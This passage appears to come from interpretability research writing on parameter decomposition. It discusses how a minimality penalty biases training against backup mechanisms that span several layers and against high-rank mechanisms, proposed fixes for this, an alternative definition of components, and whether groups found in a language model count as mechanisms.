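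Suppose a network can produce an output either through one rank-one subcomponent in a single layer or through a backup mechanism with one subcomponent in each of three layers. The minimality penalty is 1 for the single subcomponent and 3 for the backup, so training marks the backup as unimportant. If the penalty counted whole mechanisms, it would be 1 for either and would not favor the shorter one. Clustering happens after training and only groups subcomponents already marked as important, so it cannot recover the backup.

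The same bias works against high-rank mechanisms, since a block of rank 50 is penalized 50 times as much as a single subcomponent. The researchers suggest letting each subcomponent span all the layers. This would remove the bias towards single layers, because a mechanism with rank one in each of three layers would be penalized as one subcomponent, but it would not help with high rank. For high-rank mechanisms, they suggest making clustering part of training, so that members of a group can share a mask.

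Cao and colleagues instead define a component as an input direction, an output direction and an importance function together, so the contexts in which it matters are part of the mechanism. This fits how researchers usually interpret subcomponents, by looking at the texts on which they are important. But the importance function is part of the decomposition, not the target model, so a mechanism defined this way is partly a product of the method.

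The term "mechanism" fits best for groups in the toy models, such as the pieces that serve one function across three layers, because the researchers could compare those groups with the network's weights. Groups in the language model are more accurately called "candidate mechanisms". A direct test would be to give each group a single mask and repeat the search for damaging masks. Finding one should take longer with good groups than with random groups of the same size, because members whose effects cancel would share a mask and could not be removed separately.
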